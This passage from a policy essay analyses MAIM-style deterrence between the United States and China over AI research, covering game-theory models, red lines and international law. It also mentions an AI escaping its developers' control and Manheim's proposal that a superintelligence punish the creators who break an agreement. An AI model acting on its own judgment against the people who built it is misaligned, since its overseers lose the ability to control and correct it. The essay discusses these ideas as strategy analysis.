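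One remedy is to make F worse, as in the second row. MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to do this, and so rely on punishment as well as denial. Even then the threat might not be enough. Multiplying Delaney's first two figures gives a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China delays American AI by six months or more. That is below the 50% needed, and a six-month delay is much milder than the harm assumed in that row.

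The other remedy is to make restraint worth more. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is already the rational choice for each state. If so, S is higher than most governments assume, and a weaker threat would be enough to deter them. But the argument assumes that both states stop. A state that stops while its rival continues may end up dominated, which could make S lower than F, and then no threat of sabotage would persuade it to stop.

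*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, reaches a more pessimistic result. It begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation gives the United States and China the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds shared dangers to the model, such as misuse and AI that doesn't do what its developers intend.

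The formula suggests why. Suppose that a finished project has a one-in-ten chance of escaping control, and that losing control would be worth −500. V then drops from 100 to 40 (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500), and the chance of sabotage needed for deterrence in the second row falls from 50% to 29%. A government that takes this risk seriously is therefore easier to deter, and one that rates the risk high enough to make V negative doesn't need to be deterred.

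MIRI notes that a cautious government might give up a project that looks worthwhile on average, because the government could lose a huge investment or start a war. Fear could also make leaders take risks they would normally refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply that a threat can slow or redirect a project without stopping it looks much stronger in these terms. If the threat covers only recursion, a state can still choose slower research with people in charge, which may be worth nearly as much to it. This is the case in the last row of the table, where a 30% chance of sabotage is enough, and Delaney's 42% would exceed it. Protecting a recursion against attack would also take money and time, which lowers V somewhat even if no attack comes.

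This is a good reason to tie the threat to one dangerous activity, but doing so works only if the slower, permitted route is less dangerous to the rival. AI-assisted research may not be. If it is more valuable to the state that pursues it, other states may be less reassured.

### A hair-trigger balance

If governments do believe the threat, they may also become more likely to attack by mistake. The RAND critique, which Mazarr quotes, warned that the two sides would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" because neither could tell when the critical moment had come, and that this could lead to "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

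In Mazarr's view, MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace. Neither side in the Cold War could strike first without suffering retaliation, so neither had much reason to try, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. It may also reward haste, because a state that reached superintelligence before an attack could then prevent it. A developer close to superintelligence would want to speed up, and its rival would want to strike before it succeeded. Arnold describes how this could escalate, with each side preparing to attack because it expects the other to attack first.

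Root's model supports the same conclusion. The competition became less stable when preemptive strikes were allowed, and also when the game ran over many rounds, which is discouraging because repetition often helps players cooperate. There is also some evidence from RAND exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), about how the American government should respond to the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Participants who thought the first country to get it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, in which someone would normally ask whether the alarm was real.

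Hendrycks and Khoja again reply that the danger comes from the race, not from MAIM. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

Their reply works if states are already afraid, which Mazarr doubts. He writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. In that case, a declared threat could create a danger that the race had not yet produced, which is partly why he would rather have both countries promise not to attack each other's AI.

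A public red line also gives a government a new reason to act on a report that is probably false, because waiting for better evidence may make its threat look like a bluff. Without a public line, it could wait without hurting its reputation. Mild first responses would ease the pressure to act, and inspections would ease it more. Delaney thinks that whether a MAIM regime could last for years depends crucially on verification, because a state that can't confirm its rival's compliance has a reason to break the agreement first.

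## Precise, ambiguous and opposite declarations

A government that fears a rival's AI research can publish a precise red line, make a vaguer threat, promise not to attack, or say nothing. Several critics of MAIM think only a clear line will work. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), deterrence requires red lines that states can monitor and clearly communicate. It gives the example of training a model that reaches some advanced level of cyber ability, but leaves the broader question of which activities red lines should cover to further research.

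### The case for ambiguity

Hendrycks and Khoja call it "categorically false" that deterrence needs highly precise lines set in advance. A state deters others by shaping their perception of risk, which it can do by drawing a precise line, being deliberately vague, or continuing to explain its position as events unfold.

They offer two precedents for ambiguity. American generals have indicated that the United States would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure. No rival seems to want to test that threshold, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The second precedent is the law, where deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" still constrain what people do. They say tax law makes little use of such terms and is unusually fragile.

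They accept that a line can be too vague, such as "AGI". They propose that states start with ambiguous lines and sharpen them through detailed talks about how each would respond to specific developments. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested both official talks and unofficial ones between experts. If talks fail, a state can show where its line is by responding early and mildly when a rival crosses it.

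Delaney adds a precedent from air defence. It is unclear what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot.

### How well the precedents fit

The power grid's survival is weak evidence that vague threats work, because fear may not be what has kept attackers from destroying it. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of human experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease the shortage. If so, the American threat has not yet been seriously tested, but it may be soon.

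Vague threats have not stopped lesser attacks. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, describe persistent low-level activity against Western infrastructure, particularly from Russia and China. Chinese hackers have reportedly gained access to American communications, transport, energy and water systems. Hurel and Mott understand that Western governments stay vague about which cyberattacks would count as acts of war to avoid needless escalation and keep their options open. But vagueness also makes it harder to signal credibly. They recommend clearer red lines that leave enough ambiguity to judge each incident separately.

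In both cyberspace and air defence, then, a vague threat may limit hostile activity without ending it. That is tolerable when each incursion does limited harm, but less so for AI research, where salami slicing could produce what the threat was meant to prevent.

The legal comparison has a different weakness. A word like "reasonable" works in law because courts decide what it means and earlier rulings offer some guidance. Under MAIM, the rival government, rather than a court, would decide whether an AI project was intolerable, and the same government would carry out the sabotage.

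Expert discussion may not settle the matter either. The Tallinn Manual is an academic guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. *Cyber Red Lines* (Tennant, Nolan and House, 2024) reports that the experts who wrote the manual could not agree on what makes a cyberattack an "armed attack". Some required physical effects, while others looked at how severe the effects were.

The contrast with tax law is also exaggerated, since American tax law uses imprecise standards too, such as letting businesses deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses. But tax law does show one danger of precise rules, which is that people arrange their affairs to stay just within them.

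American policy on Taiwan is the best-known case of strategic ambiguity, which means deliberately leaving unclear what would trigger a response or what the response would be. Washington has long avoided a firm promise to fight for the island. Most of the ambiguity concerns the response, since a full-scale invasion would be unmistakable. A vague version of MAIM would instead leave the trigger unclear, so an American company that gradually automated its research might not know it had done something Beijing considered intolerable. Taiwan is therefore a better precedent for ambiguity about the response than about the red line.

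### What precision and vagueness cost

Tennant and colleagues review the usual objections to declared red lines in cyberspace, most of which apply to AI. A rival can operate just below the line, or cross it and force the state that declared it to choose between a response it doesn't want and losing its reputation by doing nothing. Being told what not to do may even provoke some governments. But a declared line can fill a gap in international law. According to a history by David Andelman that the article cites, lines work best when both sides accept them.

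How precisely a state declares its red line affects how its rival behaves. Suppose China would attack any American project that ran 5,000 or more automated researchers. If China says so and Washington believes it, any American government that wants to avoid an attack will keep each project to 4,999 or fewer.

If China stays vague, Washington might guess that the limit is between 2,000 and 10,000, with every number equally likely. A cautious government that accepts a 10% risk of attack would stop at 2,800. A bold one that accepts a 50% risk would go to 6,000, and China would attack. Vagueness restrains the cautious government more than the bold one, although the bold one is the greater worry. If Washington wrongly guesses that the limit is between 8,000 and 20,000, even the cautious government would go to 9,200.

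This favours being precise about the activity and less precise about the response. A precise limit would still permit activity just below it. A project with 4,999 automated researchers would be nearly as dangerous as one with 5,000, so China would have to set its limit well below the level it feared.

A government could reduce some of the disadvantages of precision by stating its red line privately. It would then face less pressure to act on doubtful reports, and its rival could comply more easily. Wildeford and Delaney note that if an American government negotiated under a Chinese threat, opponents might portray it as weak or as giving in to blackmail. Delaney suggests that Washington could avoid this by presenting a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries. But a private threat is easier to abandon, so a rival may take it less seriously.

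### Who has to hear and believe it

A well-drafted red line achieves nothing if the people who control the project ignore it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that "key stakeholders have to already believe in MAIM for MAIM to work." A government will expect sabotage mainly if it thinks its rivals see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to total dominance. If Washington thought Beijing regarded AI as an ordinary commercial technology, it could easily dismiss a Chinese red line as posturing.

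Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word", a phrase President Kennedy used during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, after an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. With AI, that person might work for a company, because, as Delaney points out, private American companies make many of the key decisions about AI development. A Chinese warning to the State Department would have to reach whoever decides how much research to hand over to AIs, and that person would have to take it seriously.

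Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident, writing that many analysts in the American national security establishment already understand the danger and that one should assume their Chinese counterparts do too. But analysts don't set policy, and Mazarr saw no sign in 2026 that either government was thinking in MAIM's terms. Hendrycks and Khoja cite no government that had declared a red line for AI research, though they would have had good reason to. The official threat they do cite, the American one about cyberattacks, concerns attacks on the United States itself. The first government to declare a line for AI would have to convince its rival both that it was ready to act and that the research was dangerous.

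### Coercion or self-defence

Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence. It can be both, since a threat may coerce a government and still be justified. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance "can be considered an act of war", and they consider sabotage a proportionate response.

International law currently gives these red lines little support. The United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening force as well as using it, so a red line backed by missiles could be unlawful before anyone fired one. The United States claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force, as Tennant and colleagues explain, but training an AI model is not a use of force. Tennant and colleagues define a red line as an act so grievous that international law would generally accept force in response. By that definition,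 automated AI research isn't a red line today. Espionage, the mildest response on MAIM's escalation ladder, is easier to defend because states generally tolerate it in peacetime.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger better, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. Norms may change, but a government that declares a red line before they do will look like an aggressor to many people.

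China's claim to self-defence would be stronger if it accepted the same limit it set for the United States. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. He also expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would agree to restrain its own development in return for an American slowdown. Offering this would also make China's threat more believable, because China would be giving up some of its own progress.

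### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of a red line, a formal promise by the United States and China not to preempt each other's AI progress. Washington could make this official doctrine, backed by transparency and public assurances. He doesn't expect promises alone to overcome the two countries' distrust of each other, but sees them as a foundation for other measures, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

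The promise is part of a strategy that Mazarr calls Resilient Equilibrium. The strategy also includes better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Its main element is resilience, meaning that American AI infrastructure and society in general could withstand attacks and accidents.

The strategy depends on slow and uneven progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, with some fields far ahead of others. Many of its benefits would take years to arrive because people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture goods. No single advance would let one country dominate, so neither country would have a strong reason to strike first.

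He accepts that a single profound threshold could change this. Intelligence recursion is an obvious candidate, and METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled makes a slow transition look less certain. Uneven progress is more plausible, because models are still weaker at judgement than at coding.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their essay before Mazarr's proposal, but it suggests how they would answer. They doubt that wary rivals would accept voluntary halts without a way to detect and stop violations, and a voluntary promise not to attack has the same weakness. They also warn that a rival could see fortifying AI projects as a drastic escalation. Another difficulty is that Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, both countries would know less about each other's AI.

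A state could combine the two approaches by promising to leave a rival's AI projects alone unless one of them began a fast recursion without other powers' agreement. That would reassure companies running ordinary services, which is also a goal of the MAIM paper. But it would preserve the threat of preemption that Mazarr wants to remove.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies more on preparation than on promises. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, so that aggression is less tempting. The strategy aims to reduce the danger whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or limit its pace.

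This avoids relying on a forecast, but the speed of a recursion still matters. If it lasted only months, a country would have little time to build defences against weapons it had never seen. The aim under MAIM would be to stop the recursion before such weapons existed.

### Threatening retaliation for sabotage

A country that wanted to keep racing could make a threat of its own. Wildeford and Delaney describe an option in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, protects those projects, and makes their progress hard for rivals to judge. They call this risky, but seem to consider it not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime that lacks well-coordinated red lines and escalation ladders. The option also keeps open the possibility of a decisive American victory.

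The threat makes the most sense if AI progress is fast, because the leader would need protection only until its advantage became decisive. If progress is slow and the gap stays small, the leader would gain less by risking a war.

It would also work better against missiles than against covert sabotage, which is harder to trace. A threat of massive retaliation for a modest cyberattack would be hard to believe. Rivals would probably avoid open attacks and rely on covert ones, which work less well as warnings.

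A commenter defending MAIM beneath the article called such a threat of retaliation "effective hardening", because it protects a project much as concrete would, but thought a rival might see it as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably take it as confirmation that the country making the threat was bidding for dominance. If China had already promised to sabotage a recursion and the United States had promised to retaliate, then once the recursion began, they could avoid war only if one of them broke its promise.

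### Letting the superintelligence punish defectors

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a declaration that no state would have to enforce. Countries and companies would publicly agree that anyone who breaks an agreement on building superintelligence should lose more than they gain. The superintelligence would carry out the punishment.

Manheim reasons that an AI roughly aligned with human values would understand treachery. If people had discussed the agreement widely enough, the AI would probably learn of it from its training data, and its creators would find it almost impossible to hide the agreement from it. The AI might then punish its creators or refuse to reward them. If it cared nothing for such agreements, its creators would have been even more foolish to build it.

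To deter defection, the penalty has to exceed the gain unless enforcement is certain. Let G be the gain from defecting, q the chance that the AI enforces the agreement, and m the penalty as a multiple of G. If holding back is worth nothing, defecting is worth G(1 − qm) on average, so the penalty deters once q is greater than 1/m. For example, a penalty of five times the gain would deter if the chance of enforcement were above 20%.

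The proposal makes no assumption about how fast AI will progress, and it needs neither inspectors nor saboteurs. It is vulnerable to an AI that obeys its creators and ignores everyone else's agreements. Manheim thinks building one would be self-defeating, because nobody could trust it. But a government seeking dominance would want that kind of obedience and might believe it could get it.

Delaney considers a more concrete safeguard, in which the United States gives its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments. The AI would also have to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. He doubts that the United States would restrict itself this much.

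A rival that shared Hendrycks and Khoja's fear of losing control would not want to wait to find out whether the finished system punished its makers. It could still endorse Manheim's agreement alongside a red line, because the agreement is meant to reinforce whatever other rules states adopt.
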